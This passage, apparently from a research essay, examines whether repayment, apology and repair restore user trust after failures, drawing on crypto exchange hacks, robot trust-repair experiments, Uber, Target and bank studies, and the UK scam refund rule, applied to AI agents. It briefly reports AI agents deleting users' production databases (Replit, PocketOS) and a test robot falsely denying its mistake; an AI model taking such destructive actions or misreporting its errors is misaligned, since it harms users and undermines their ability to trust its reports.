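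Al Bayan's *«بينانس» تفقد جزءاً من حصتها السوقية.. والمنافسون يقتنصون الفرص* (2026) reported on 3 November that Binance's market share had fallen and competitors had gained. Two days later, Daodu's *Binance Has Replaced 98% of the Hacked Coins* (2026) noted that outsiders still could not verify Binance's main evidence of recovery, and that Binance had just had a second security scare. These figures cover only the first week, so they cannot show whether customers will leave gradually over a longer period.

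Some customers said they stayed for reasons other than safety. Vincent Liu, chief investment officer of the trading firm Kronos Research, planned to leave the firm's money on Binance because anyone who wanted to trade crypto "will have to be on Binance". Claims Journal's *Binance Details $3.6 Billion in Net Outflows After Cyber Theft* (2026) reports that Binance held $171 billion just before the theft, while the next-largest exchange held about $29 billion.

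Another trading firm, SQS, planned to withdraw only part of its money from Binance and keep using the exchange for hedging as much as before, according to Claims Journal. It had about 25% of its trading capital there and intended to withdraw about a third of that. This would leave about 17% of its trading capital exposed to another theft. A user who narrows an AI agent's permissions but gives it the same work is doing something similar. Counts of trades or active accounts would not reveal this kind of change.

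### Why repayment looks so effective

In the table, exchanges that repaid quickly kept most of their business, and those that could not repay closed or shut their customers out for months or years. But the exchanges that repaid already had money, so we can't tell from the table whether fast repayment restores trust. A rich exchange can usually also offer better prices and a wider choice of coins, which would bring customers back even if repayment did nothing for their trust.

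Exchanges that close also drop out of the comparison. Suppose ten equally large exchanges each suffer a theft. Five repay their customers, but nervous customers still withdraw 3% of the deposits. The other five cannot repay and close. Data from the surviving exchanges would show that 97% of deposits stayed, even though half of all the customers could not choose whether to stay. Closures were nearly this common in the early years. Fortune reported research by Tyler Moore and colleagues on exchanges that operated between 2009 and March 2015, which found that 33% had been hacked and 48% had closed, though not always because of a hack.

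The outflows also didn't closely track the size of the theft or the promise to repay. HTX promised full compensation for a $30 million theft but had a net outflow more than eight times that amount, whereas Binance's outflow was smaller than its theft. HTX had also been hacked two months earlier, and thieves had just taken about $200 million from two related platforms, so its customers had better reason to expect another loss. However, the HTX figure covers 15 days and the Binance figure about two. None of these figures excludes what customers would have withdrawn anyway, which could be estimated by comparison with similar exchanges.

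### Protection funds after they pay out

Some exchanges keep a fund to cover thefts. Binance used its Secure Asset Fund for Users (SAFU) to cover its 2019 loss, and forum users who were not worried often mentioned the fund. Unlike with deposit insurance, the exchange pays for and controls the fund, so a large enough theft can exhaust both the fund and the exchange's other money.

Repaying customers after a theft can leave an exchange with less money to cover the next one, as happened at Bitget. It had cited a $464 million fund to reassure customers, but after the $388 million theft the fund held less than $200 million. Bitget's chief executive, Gracy Chen, promised to raise it above $300 million within a week, which would still not have covered a second theft of the same size. Customers who had lost nothing in September could therefore have been at greater risk of losing money in October,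 unless Bitget had become harder to rob or had enough other money to cover a second loss. In 2026 Binance needed its corporate treasury as well as its emergency and insurance funds to replace the stolen coins.

### People who lost money to a fraud

Most of these customers either got their money back or used a different exchange from the one that failed. *How Crypto Fraud Affects Investor Behavior*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Ben Lourie and colleagues, describes a study that used bank and card records to compare customers of Coinseed with similar crypto investors who had not used it. Coinseed was a trading app that the SEC and New York's attorney general sued in February 2021 and that shut down that September. Coinseed's customers put about 36.5% less money into other crypto platforms, and the effect lasted for at least a year.

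This reaction lasted much longer than the three months that Ding and colleagues found. The measure used here also reflects reliance better, because it counts the money people newly entrusted to a platform. The two studies are hard to compare directly because one tracked transactions and the other dollar amounts, but the contrast fits Liu and colleagues' finding that former FTX customers were more likely to move their crypto than people who had only heard about the collapse.

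Investors with more financial literacy cut back more. Lourie and colleagues think this is because such investors are better at reassessing risk. But they measured literacy by income, news reading and experience of conventional investing, so these investors may instead have had more places to put their money.

Coinseed's customers also invested less in conventional markets, although fraud at one crypto app is little evidence about an index fund. They invested about $265 a month less than before in crypto and conventional assets combined, a drop of 34.7%. Lourie and colleagues interpret this as a general loss of trust, but part of the drop could simply be because people who lost money had less left to invest.

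## Whether repayment, apology and fast repair win users back

Companies usually respond to a failure in several ways at once. Replit admitted its failure, promised a refund and announced a repair within days, so we can't tell from Lemkin's return which of these mattered. Experiments can test each response separately, but most use robots and chatbots whose mistakes do little harm. The best evidence on compensation comes from customers of Sony, Target, Uber and a large American bank.

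### Admitting and explaining the error

An admission is mainly evidence of honesty, but it may also let users undo a failure they hadn't noticed. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026), people built LEGO cars with guidance from a language-model chat assistant. Participants trusted the assistant significantly more when it communicated its mistakes than when it made no attempt at repair, and early messages tended to work better than late ones.

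Klein and colleagues conclude that communicating failures is important for calibrating trust. But if participants were already too willing to follow the assistant's instructions, an admission of failure that raised their trust made that trust less well calibrated. A misplaced brick is also easy to see and remove, unlike a deleted database, so the findings may not apply to failures that are harder to fix.

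In *Oops, I Did It Again*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) found something similar with robots that failed at a physical task. Their 54 participants gave higher ratings to robots that showed awareness of a failure. Repeated identical failures also lowered trust less than a mixture of different ones. That may be sensible, because people can prepare for a fault they have seen before, and a mixture suggests the robot has several faults.

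An explanation can do more than an admission if it tells users when the failure is likely to happen again. TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* describes an experiment in which 261 people used a conversational agent that failed. Some then got a human-like response (an apology or a question about where the error was), and others got a technical one (an explanation of the agent's answer or a set of alternatives to choose from). Both types restored stated trust about equally, but the technical responses led to significantly more continued use. However, alternatives also make it easier to finish the task, so users who got them may have stayed for convenience. *Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025), an earlier paper from the same project, reported that asking users questions did not raise trust compared with no repair.

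The content of an explanation also affects how well it repairs trust. *Trust violations due to error or choice* describes an experiment in which a robot or virtual human led participants along a route and was supposed to warn them of danger. After they met a hazard, it explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the hazard as a detection failure repaired every aspect of trustworthiness, while explaining it as a choice repaired only perceived ability. This difference is reasonable, because a partner that knowingly risks other people's safety may do so again even with better sensors.

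This gives vendors a reason to describe a failure as a malfunction, and users of an AI agent usually can't check such a description.

### Apologies, denials and promises

An apology can include regret, an explanation, acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness, according to *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*. Two studies of "apology" may therefore test different messages. Regret alone gives the user no information about how often the system will fail, so it can only restore trust by showing respect or good intentions.

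In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 when a robot failed to deliver materials. After the robot apologized with a sad face on its display, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In a second task, the apology recovered 38%. The robot had done no further work in between, so participants had no new evidence of its reliability. Some of this trust might have returned without an apology, as it did in Lee and Moray's milk plant study.

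Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, tested whether the effect of an apology depends on people thinking the robot has feelings. Online, 400 participants checked the boxes that a simulated warehouse robot picked. For 320 participants, the robot picked the wrong box three times out of ten. After each error it apologised, denied the error, promised to do better or stayed silent, depending on the group.

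Participants rated beforehand how capable they thought the robot was of conscious experience, such as emotion. With each extra point on that scale, the change in trust was 0.44 points more favourable after the robot apologised, 0.32 points after it falsely denied picking the wrong box, and 0.15 points after it stayed silent. Apologies therefore seem to work best on people who believe the machine can feel sorry. Esterwood and Robert conclude that denials also work better on such people, but this is less secure because the difference between denial and silence was not statistically significant.

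Other experiments suggest that denials can backfire. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that a robot's denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation did. Participants in the 82-person experiment in *I Don't Believe You* (2019) were more likely to retaliate against a robot that denied a breach of integrity.

Repeated failures limit how much trust any message can restore. In another experiment by Esterwood and Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes (University of Michigan School of Information, *Robot*, 2023). After the third, none of the four strategies (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. *When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests the mistakes may have come too close together for trust to recover.

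Full recovery of trust may not have been desirable anyway. Suppose a participant in the warehouse task starts with an estimated error rate of 5%, held as firmly as if they had seen one error in 20 boxes. After three errors in the next ten boxes, the updating formula gives 4/30, or 13%, and an apology doesn't change the error count. Esterwood is right, though, that a robot that learns from its mistakes may never get the chance to show it, which is another example of the hot stove effect.

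A promise should help because it gives users a standard to hold the company to, but that also makes it risky. According to the literature review in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. This reaction can be justified, because the user has seen both an error and a broken promise. A specific promise is more useful than a general one. The warehouse robot promised "I'll do better next time", which gives no reason to expect fewer errors over the long run. Replit promised to separate development databases from live ones, which customers can check.

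### Restoring what the user lost

Restoring deleted data reduces the loss and, unlike an apology, gives users evidence of how much damage the next failure might do. A user who has seen a database restored within 30 minutes has reason to think that another deletion would be less disastrous, although no less likely.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the data was restored. PocketOS recovered its database after Railway's chief executive stepped in, and a customer whose story had not drawn millions of views might have waited longer. Other users can learn much more about their own risk from a restore that any customer can start from a menu. The experiments described here do not test restoring data separately from any accompanying apology, explanation or payment, so the effect of restoring data alone on reliance is unknown.

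Some losses can't be reversed. In 2020, thieves obtained customer records from Ledger, which makes devices for storing crypto keys offline. The names, addresses and phone numbers of about 272,000 customers later appeared online. The devices were not compromised, but customers had more reason to worry about their own safety, because criminals now knew where to find people who owned crypto. *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (Abramova and Böhme, 2023) surveyed 104 of the victims and found that they judged the quality of the device separately from the breach. This is a better response than distrusting everything the company does, although the respondents were unusually security-conscious and had chosen to answer an unexpected email.

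### Compensation after the Sony and Target breaches

Money can make up for a loss, and customers may also take it as evidence that the company is fair. In April 2011, hackers broke into Sony's PlayStation Network and compromised more than 77 million accounts. The network was down for over three weeks. In early June, Sony offered every user free games, temporary access to premium features and a year of credit monitoring.

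In *User Compensation as a Data Breach Recovery Action*, Goode, Hoehle and colleagues (2017) surveyed 557 customers in May, while the network was still recovering, and 144 of them again in July. On seven-point scales, customers' ratings averaged 4.99 for the compensation they expected in May and 4.01 for what they felt they had received by July.

Compensation below expectations hurt ratings of service quality and intentions to keep using the network more than compensation above expectations helped them. A large mismatch in either direction reduced intentions to buy from Sony again. The fitted equation predicts that, among customers who expected a 5, those who felt they had received a 5 would score roughly 0.94 points higher on intention to buy again than those who felt they had received a 4, and roughly 0.66 points higher than those who felt they had received a 6.

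Hoehle suggests in University of Arkansas' *Meeting Customer Expectations Critical in Response to Data Breach, Study Finds* that an overreaction can make customers "suspicious that there may be more to the breach". But the study can't show whether offering more compensation would have lost Sony sales, because Sony offered everyone the same package. The customers who seemed overcompensated had expected less or thought more highly of the same games. Customers also rated the compensation and their future intentions in the same survey, so people who liked Sony may have given higher answers to both.

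*Impact of Customer Compensation Strategies on Outcomes* (Hoehle et al., 2022) found much the same pattern among Target's customers, more than 110 million of whom had their data stolen in 2013. It surveyed 388 of these customers just after Target confirmed the breach and again after Target had compensated them. Customers who felt they got more than they expected judged the response less fair than customers whose expectations were met, and so did customers who felt they got less. These judgments were associated with plans to keep shopping at Target, recommendations to others and complaints online. *Big data breaches* (Kude, Hoehle and Sykes, 2017) surveyed 212 Target customers and found that personality and social surroundings affected how people perceived the compensation, which is another reason not to treat these perceptions as amounts of money.

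After Target's data breach, customers reacted well to a 10% discount but had mixed reactions to free credit monitoring, according to the University of Arkansas' *Throwing Money at Data Breach May Make It Worse*. Yet only the credit monitoring could reduce the remaining harm, by alerting people when someone misused their details. The discount gave customers a reason to come back but did nothing about the stolen data. A vendor that chose between the two by asking customers which they preferred could leave them happier but less well protected.

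### When paying is evidence

The strongest test of apologies and money is an experiment with 1.5 million Uber riders whose trips took longer than Uber first estimated, reported in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019). Three of the four researchers worked for Uber at the time. Some riders received an apology by email soon after the trip, with or without a $5 coupon. Without an apology, a late trip reduced a rider's later spending by 5–10%.

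An apology without a coupon had little effect and sometimes made things worse. The coupon raised later demand, and the benefit was still detectable three months later, even after subtracting the coupon's cost. A $5 coupon had a larger effect after a bad ride than at a random time, so the lower price doesn't explain the whole effect. After several late trips, repeated apologies could be worse than fewer, particularly when they included a promise to do better.

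Halperin and colleagues explain the coupon's effect as a costly signal. Customers of a bad company will eventually find out that it is bad and leave. A good company can expect to keep its customers longer, so it has more to gain from paying to win them back. If this makes good companies more likely to pay, payment is evidence of quality.

How strongly repayment suggests that a vendor has fixed the cause of a failure depends on how often vendors that haven't fixed it also repay. Suppose half of all vendors fix the cause, and 80% of those repay their customers, compared with 40% of the rest. A customer who has been repaid can then raise the estimated probability of a fix from 50% to 67%. If every vendor repaid, because the law required it or the sums were trivial, repayment would not change that estimate. Repayment could also mainly be evidence that a vendor has money, as may have been the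 case with the hacked exchanges that could afford to repay.

Apologies worked better for riders with less experience of Uber, which fits the updating formula, since one more piece of evidence changes little for someone who has already taken many trips. They also worked better after slightly late and extremely late trips than after moderately late ones. Halperin and colleagues had predicted this because extreme delays are more likely to come from traffic or weather than from a bad company. But their model assumes that delays follow a normal distribution, with the same spread for good and bad companies and a higher average for bad ones, so every extra minute makes a bad company more likely. If the averages were 2 and 6 minutes and the standard deviation was 4, a six-minute delay would be 1.6 times as likely from the bad company, and a 16-minute delay 20 times as likely. The finding may be real,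 but because this model doesn't explain it, the finding is a weak basis for predicting how users would respond to an apology for a very serious agent failure.

### Refunded customers who still left

Somanchi and Telang (2016), in *Security, Fraudulent transactions and Customer Loyalty*, studied about 500,000 customers of a large American bank, close to 20,000 of whom had reported unauthorized transactions. The bank refunded these customers in full within ten days. Somanchi and Telang compared each victim with three customers who had suffered no fraud, matched on time with the bank, balances and account use.

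Victims were 3 percentage points more likely to close all their accounts within six months. The effect is modest, but it shows that a prompt refund did not fully restore the relationship. It doesn't show how much the refund helped, because no comparable group of victims went without one. The bank rejected claims only where it had decided that the charge was valid.

Somanchi and Telang argue that many victims left because nobody could tell them who was responsible or whether it would happen again. The effect on departures was much smaller when the bank had traced the charge, for example to a merchant's error or a member of the customer's household.

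A later study by Kanuri, Somanchi and Telang looked at 422,953 bank customers over five years. Fraud victims whose cases remained unexplained were about 40% more likely to leave than customers who had never suffered fraud, according to the Mendoza School of Business. When the bank identified the culprit, 62% fewer victims left. Banking Dive reports that victims in these solved cases were more likely to stay than customers who had never experienced fraud.

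### The service recovery paradox

Marketing researchers call this kind of result the service recovery paradox, in which a customer whose problem the company handles well ends up happier than one who never had a problem. A reasonable explanation is that customers can't see how a company handles failures until one happens, and a good recovery shows them that a failure would do less harm than they feared.

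The evidence that good recovery raises satisfaction is much stronger than the evidence that it raises loyalty. *Service Recovery Paradox: A Meta-Analysis* (de Matos, Henrique and Rossi, 2007) found a significant positive effect on satisfaction but none on intentions to buy again, recommendations or the company's image. The effect on satisfaction also varied with the type of service, whether the participants were students, and whether the study followed people over time. A company that surveyed only satisfaction could therefore wrongly believe that its failures were winning it customers.

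The bank result is more impressive because it is about behaviour, but the cases in which the bank found the culprit were not a random sample. A customer whose relative made the charge has little reason to blame the bank. Investigations also take time, and customers who closed their accounts early may have been less likely to learn the outcome. Either would make identifying the culprit look more effective than it was.

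Good outcomes were also rare. *Customers can become more loyal if their banks solve fraud cases*, a Cobb County Courier article by one of the researchers, reports that there were 22,953 victims and that the bank identified the culprit in about 13% of cases. If the 87% of victims whose cases went unsolved were 40% more likely to leave than other customers, and the remaining 13% were 62% less likely, victims as a whole were about 27% more likely to leave. The bank would have kept more customers by preventing the fraud.

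### Speed and amount

A fast response can mean a fast message, a fast payment or a fast repair. A fast payment reduces the harm of being without the money and may also show that the company is competent or has cash available. A fast repair shortens the time in which the same failure can happen again, but only if the company has found the right cause.

The field studies do not separate the effect of repayment speed from the effect of the amount. Sony made everyone the same offer about six weeks after its network went down. All the bank's refunds were for the full amount and arrived within ten days. Uber varied whether riders got $5 or nothing, but sent its apologies soon after the trip. It also sent a coupon at a random time, but that coupon was unconnected to a bad ride, so it does not show the effect of a late apology. Some exchanges repaid users quickly and in full, so the two effects cannot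 be separated there either. To separate them, a company would have to vary the amount and the timing independently after the same kind of failure.

Experiments on the timing of messages have had mixed results. Early messages tended to work better in the LEGO experiment. But *When Robots Say No* cites a simulated evacuation in which more people followed a robot if it tried to repair trust during the emergency than if it had tried just after its earlier mistake. People may respond most to a message that arrives when they have to decide. For an agent, that could be the next time the user is about to delegate a similar task, possibly weeks after the failure.

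### Whether the renewed trust was deserved

Sony's and Target's customers reported their satisfaction, sense of fairness and intentions. The Uber and bank studies measured what people did, but these measures also miss a lot. A bank customer who kept one account open would count as having stayed, even if they had moved most of their savings elsewhere or started checking every statement.

Evidence that customers came back also doesn't show whether they should have. The robot in the warehouse experiment picked the wrong box three times in ten whether or not it apologised. Uber's coupons did not make later trips more punctual, yet riders who got them spent more. The spending figures don't show whether the coupons corrected an overreaction to one late trip or brought riders back to a worse service when they had good reason to use another. Esterwood and Robert warn that an effective repair message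 can lead people to trust a robot when they should not.

An experiment could test whether an apology and a refund win back users' reliance on an agent regardless of its risk of failure. Some users would get a version with half the failure rate, others would keep the old one, and half of each group would get an apology and a refund. If these raised delegation as much among users of the old version as among users of the improved one, they would be winning back reliance regardless of the risk.

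The right level of reliance also depends on the alternatives. Catching one thief doesn't protect a bank from others, so customers who stayed because the thief was caught may have been too reassured. But those who left were not necessarily safer. Somanchi and Telang point out that customers may rightly believe other banks have similar weaknesses. The researchers had data from only one bank, so they couldn't tell whether customers who left suffered less fraud at their next one.

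## Whether people who are repaid take less care

Repaying users after a failure can leave them worse prepared for the next one in two ways. They may take less care because someone else bears part of the loss, which is known as moral hazard. They may also not count the failure as one if it cost them nothing in the end, so their estimate of the risk stays too low.

Repayment can keep a user from raising her estimate of the failure rate or remove her reason to check, and either can happen without the other. In the earlier example, one failure should double the user's estimate from 0.33% to 0.66% and make checking worthwhile. If the vendor refunds her $5,000 loss and she remembers the task as one that turned out fine, her estimate stays at about 0.33% and she carries on without checks. A second user correctly raises her estimate to 0.66% but expects the vendor to refund any later loss too. She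 also carries on without checks, because a $15 check would protect only the vendor's money.

An accurate incident report would help the first user but make no difference to the second. If users bore part of the loss, the second would have a reason to check, and the first might also be less likely to forget that something went wrong.

### Near misses that people count as successes

The best evidence about the weaker signal comes from research on near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but, by luck or rescue, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that organizations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from near misses, because managers judge them as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, they showed two groups the same failure statistics but gave only one group an extra paragraph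 about a near miss. This design separates the risk people feel from the risk they could calculate.

*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) later tested the idea on floods and hurricanes. Members of the public and professional risk experts chose how much flood insurance to buy. People who had experienced a near miss chose less insurance than people who hadn't, and some chose none, despite being told the risk was high. In a second part, people who had escaped a disaster by chance were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. Newswise reports that the experts reacted the same way as the public, so general knowledge of risk did not protect them from the effect.

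Participants responded to written scenarios, and people facing real storms may behave differently. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Some people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then missed the state. When Hurricane Fran approached, the earlier false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to leave.

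### Why a restored database resembles a near miss

People in the hurricane scenarios knew the odds, so escaping damage once gave them no reason to buy less insurance. Users of agents rarely know the odds, so they have good reason to learn from both a deletion and the recovery that follows.

Suppose a user thinks the agent deletes something important in 1 task out of 300, and that half of such deletions would be permanent. She expects a permanent loss in about 0.17% of tasks. The agent then deletes a database, and the hosting company restores it. She doubles her estimate of the deletion rate to 2 in 300. If her guess about backups was as firm as if it came from seeing one restore succeed and one fail, she now expects a third of deletions to be permanent. Her estimate of permanent loss rises by about a third, to 0.22%, even though she lost nothing permanently. That estimate should fall only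 if she held her guess about backups less than about half as firmly.

How people see a near miss may depend on how others describe it to them. Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. People take fewer precautions against the next hazard after a near miss they see as resilient, and more after one they see as vulnerable.

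The PocketOS deletion fits both descriptions. The quick recovery makes the system look resilient, but it came only after the backups had seemed lost and the founder had spent a day rebuilding bookings. A company that writes its own incident report has a commercial reason to emphasize the recovery.

Dillon thinks near misses mainly change how bad people expect a disaster to be, not how likely they think it is. If that is also true of agent failures, a survey that asks users only how often they expect the agent to fail could miss the effect. After a quick restore, a user might expect failures as often as before but worry less about the damage, and so leave the agent with broad permissions.

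These findings apply less well to refunds than to restored data. When a user gets a refund, the harm has still happened and somebody else has paid for it. The user usually had to notice the loss and ask for the money, which makes it harder to remember the event as a success.

### Insured depositors in a bank run

Deposit insurance is more relevant to moral hazard because the promise of repayment comes before anything goes wrong. Insured depositors have little reason to check whether their bank is sound, so the bank can take more risks without losing them. This is the standard economic objection to deposit insurance, and one reason governments supervise the banks they insure.

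Iyer and Puri (2012), in *Understanding Bank Runs*, studied the depositors of a single bank during and after a run. The bank was in India and the data recorded withdrawals minute by minute, according to an NBER summary of an earlier version of the paper (*Understanding Bank Runs*, 2008). Uninsured depositors were the most likely to withdraw. Insurance only partly prevented withdrawals, so some insured depositors ran too. They may have feared a long wait for their money, not known they were insured, or not believed in the guarantee.

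So a promise of repayment reduced people's alarm but did not remove it. The size of the difference between insured and uninsured depositors is hard to interpret, however, because deposit insurance usually covers each person only up to a limit. Uninsured depositors therefore tend to have larger balances, which give them more reason to act whatever they think of the bank.

The bank was solvent, so the depositors who stayed calm were right about it. Insurance would presumably also calm depositors at a failing bank, who would then be ignoring a real problem. The study covers withdrawals in a crisis, so it cannot show whether insured depositors choose riskier banks in normal times, which is the main concern about moral hazard.

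Iyer and Puri also found that depositors who withdrew their money during the bank run did not come back, which resembles the hot stove effect. A guarantee that users know about in advance might keep some of them from leaving, whereas a refund comes after some have already left. But the comparison with agents is loose, because a depositor protects herself with one withdrawal, while the user of an agent has to keep checking its work.

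### The UK's refund rule for scam victims

A recent British rule provides a larger test. In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The victim approves the payment but is wrong about its purpose or recipient, much as a user may approve an agent's action without understanding what it will do.

Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most of these victims, normally within five business days. The firm that sent the payment refunds the customer and can recover half from the firm that received it. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets a maximum of £85,000 per claim. The rule doesn't cover international payments, transfers to a customer's own account at a crypto exchange, or disputes with genuine sellers.

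Firms may also deduct an excess of up to £100, which the regulator introduced to limit moral hazard. The excess matters most for small losses. If a firm deducts the full £100, someone who loses £150 on trainers that never arrive bears two-thirds of the loss, while someone who loses £10,000 bears 1%.

The other safeguard is a standard of caution with four parts. Customers should:

- pay attention to a specific warning, from their payment firm or a public authority, that a payment is likely to be a scam;
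- report a scam promptly once they suspect it;
- answer the firm's reasonable questions about the claim;
- agree to a police report if the firm asks for one.

A firm can refuse a refund only if it proves that the customer failed to meet the standard through gross negligence, which the Payment Systems Regulator describes as a "significant degree of carelessness". Firms can't apply the standard or the excess to customers whose circumstances made them especially vulnerable to the scam.

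Only the first part of the standard concerns care before the money leaves the account. A customer who sends money to a stranger without any checks meets that part if nobody gave them a specific warning. This gives customers a reason to heed warnings but little reason to investigate on their own.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) reports that many in the industry argued the proposals would increase moral hazard, especially if firms could refuse repayment only to grossly negligent customers.

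### Whether British customers became less careful

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned to assess the rule's first year, found no evidence that customers had become less careful. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) came to a similar conclusion from data up to March 2026, by which time firms had refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified. Frontier Economics put refunds at 65% of all losses to these scams, including those that did not qualify, up from 54% before the rule.

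The available measures would have missed a moderate change in how careful people were, so finding no evidence of carelessness doesn't show that people were just as careful. Firms rejected about 3% of claims because customers had not taken enough care, but nobody recorded such cases before the rule, so we can't tell whether 3% is a rise or a fall. Firms also used the exception very differently, with one rejecting more than a quarter of claims on these grounds and others rejecting none. Because gross negligence is hard to prove, many customers could become somewhat more careless without changing the 3% figure.

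Frontier Economics also looked at the share of claims that came from people who had claimed before. The share was already rising before the rule and rose no faster afterwards. This is better evidence because it includes a comparison over time. However, the data only captured repeat claims to the same firm, and would miss people who became careless without having claimed before.

In one survey, 53% of people who had received a refund after a scam were confident they would get their money back after a future scam, compared with 30% of victims who had not received a refund and 25% of people who had never been victims. Moral hazard requires people to expect repayment, but this expectation doesn't show that they took less care. The expectation may also be accurate, because some firms refund far more than others and a customer of a generous firm has good reason to expect a second refund.

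The people interviewed for the evaluation disagreed roughly in line with their interests. Consumer groups told Frontier Economics that there was "no evidence whatsoever" of widespread moral hazard. Some payment firms, which have to pay the refunds, believed customers now had less reason to be careful, although one admitted, "We can't prove it's a consequence". Several thought the problem would appear first in small purchases, such as trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace. On such purchases, a £100 excess would leave customers with much of the loss, if firms chose to charge it.

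The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month before the rule to an average of about 34,700 a month afterwards, but it rose again in spring and summer 2025, which fits the firms' prediction. Frontier Economics found that the rise was concentrated in low-value scams, particularly purchase and advance-fee scams. Careless shoppers could have caused this, but so could a change in fraudsters' tactics. Some evidence suggested that fraudsters were persuading victims to make several small payments instead of one large one, which would raise the number of payments without more people falling for scams.

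### Why the total fell

The total value of these scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. This doesn't rule out moral hazard, because payment firms strengthened their controls over the same period. If the controls alone would have cut losses by 30%, and customers' carelessness then raised the remaining losses by 13%, the total would still have fallen by 21%. The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluation had no unaffected group of customers to compare against and couldn't separate the two effects.

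The firms themselves did appear to take more care. The five firms with the highest rates of scam money received, relative to their size, cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Frontier Economics attributes this difference partly to the rule, because firms with more fraud had more to pay. Some of the difference would probably have occurred anyway, since unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average. But interviews with the firms indicated that the prospect of paying refunds had led them to invest in prevention. Refunds can therefore weaken the incentive to take care for those who are repaid and strengthen it for those who pay, and the effect on total losses depends on which group is better able to prevent the failures.

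Losses also grew on payments that the rule does not cover. Scam payments to foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and those to crypto exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million. The prospect of a refund under the rule can't explain these increases. Fraudsters may have moved to payments that firms watched less closely, though the crypto losses had been growing since early 2023.

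False claims are a separate problem from carelessness, because the person claiming has invented the scam. In Frontier Economics' data, suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but a small number of firms accounted for the increase. Confirmed cases made up only 0.2% of claims.

### A small change that few people knew about

The rule is also a weaker test than it appears, because many victims were already getting refunds. Large banks had followed a voluntary refund code since 2019, and by 2022 it covered about 90% of relevant transactions. Across the market, the new rule raised the refunded share of losses by only 11 percentage points.

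Only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule in January 2025, and the rest couldn't have taken less care because of it. If that 24% had become 10% more likely to fall for a scam and everyone else had stayed the same, the number of victims would have risen by about 2.4%, which would be very hard to detect while firms were changing their controls.

Some firms replied that the rule could affect even customers who did not know about it. They argued that it is harder to make people take a warning seriously when the firm can no longer honestly tell them that they will lose the money. This is plausible, and it would also apply to agents. A warning such as "this could cost you $5,000" is less alarming if the vendor has promised a full refund.

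The British results are a limited guide to agents because awareness was low. A vendor that offered a guarantee would probably advertise it, and daily users would soon learn whether refunds were easy to get. Checking an agent's work also takes time, so users would have a reason to skip it many times a day, whereas most people rarely meet a convincing scammer. Moral hazard could therefore be stronger among agent users than among British bank customers.

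### Losses that money does not cover

Even so, there is good reason to expect the effect to be small, because customers who expect a full refund still have reasons to avoid being scammed. Few refunds cover everything a person loses. In the survey behind the evaluation, 85% of scam victims reported long-term effects, and Frontier Economics points out that shame, distress and self-doubt do not disappear when the money is returned.

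The same is true of agents, perhaps more so. Repaying PocketOS would not have restored the bookings of customers who were already waiting at the rental counter. If an agent publishes private information, payment can't make it private again. Users who understand this will still guard against these failures, though they may stop checking for smaller ones that a refund fully covers, such as wasted usage fees.

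Care also can't prevent every loss, and moral hazard can only add losses that care would have prevented. Payment firms told Frontier Economics that some victims refuse to believe they are being deceived, even after several phone calls from experienced staff. The risk of losing their savings had not made these people careful, so a promise of repayment could hardly have made them much less careful.

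Better information can help where stronger incentives don't. One bank added an indicator to its app that shows customers whether the bank is really calling them, and introduced new rules for detecting suspicious payments. It reported that scams impersonating the bank fell by more than 70%. This is the bank's own figure, and it doesn't separate the effects of the two measures, but it suggests that some customers had been deceived because they had no easy way to check, even though they had plenty to lose.

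How much repayment reduces users' care with agents probably depends on the kind of care. If real users refuse dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers did, approval prompts already give little protection, and repayment can't reduce it much further. Repayment could have a larger effect on precautions that people take in advance, such as limiting what an access token can do or keeping a separate backup. These can work well, but they take effort, and a user who expects a refund may not bother.

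### Refunds that bring failures to light

Refunds can also make a risk more visible, because people have to report a loss to get their money back. Under the British rule, the victim's firm has two hours after a claim to notify the firm that received the payment, which can then investigate the fraudster's account. The Payment Systems Regulator planned to publish a report in December 2026 on the platforms and services that fraudsters most often use to reach victims. A refund might therefore make the person who receives it less wary while helping others learn where the danger is.

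This benefit has not yet been proven. In the survey, 49% of victims had not tried to get their money back. Of those, 45% had not realized they could or thought the money was gone for good. Frontier Economics found no conclusive evidence that the rule had made victims more willing to come forward.

Agent vendors could learn more about failures by asking users to describe them before paying refunds. A claim that included the agent's logs and permissions would provide more information than a complaint on Reddit. The vendor also knows how many tasks its agents carried out, so it could calculate the rate of reported failures, which incident databases can't provide. Automatic credits would be more convenient for users, but the vendor wouldn't get this information unless it had detected the failure itself.

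### Testing the two effects with agents

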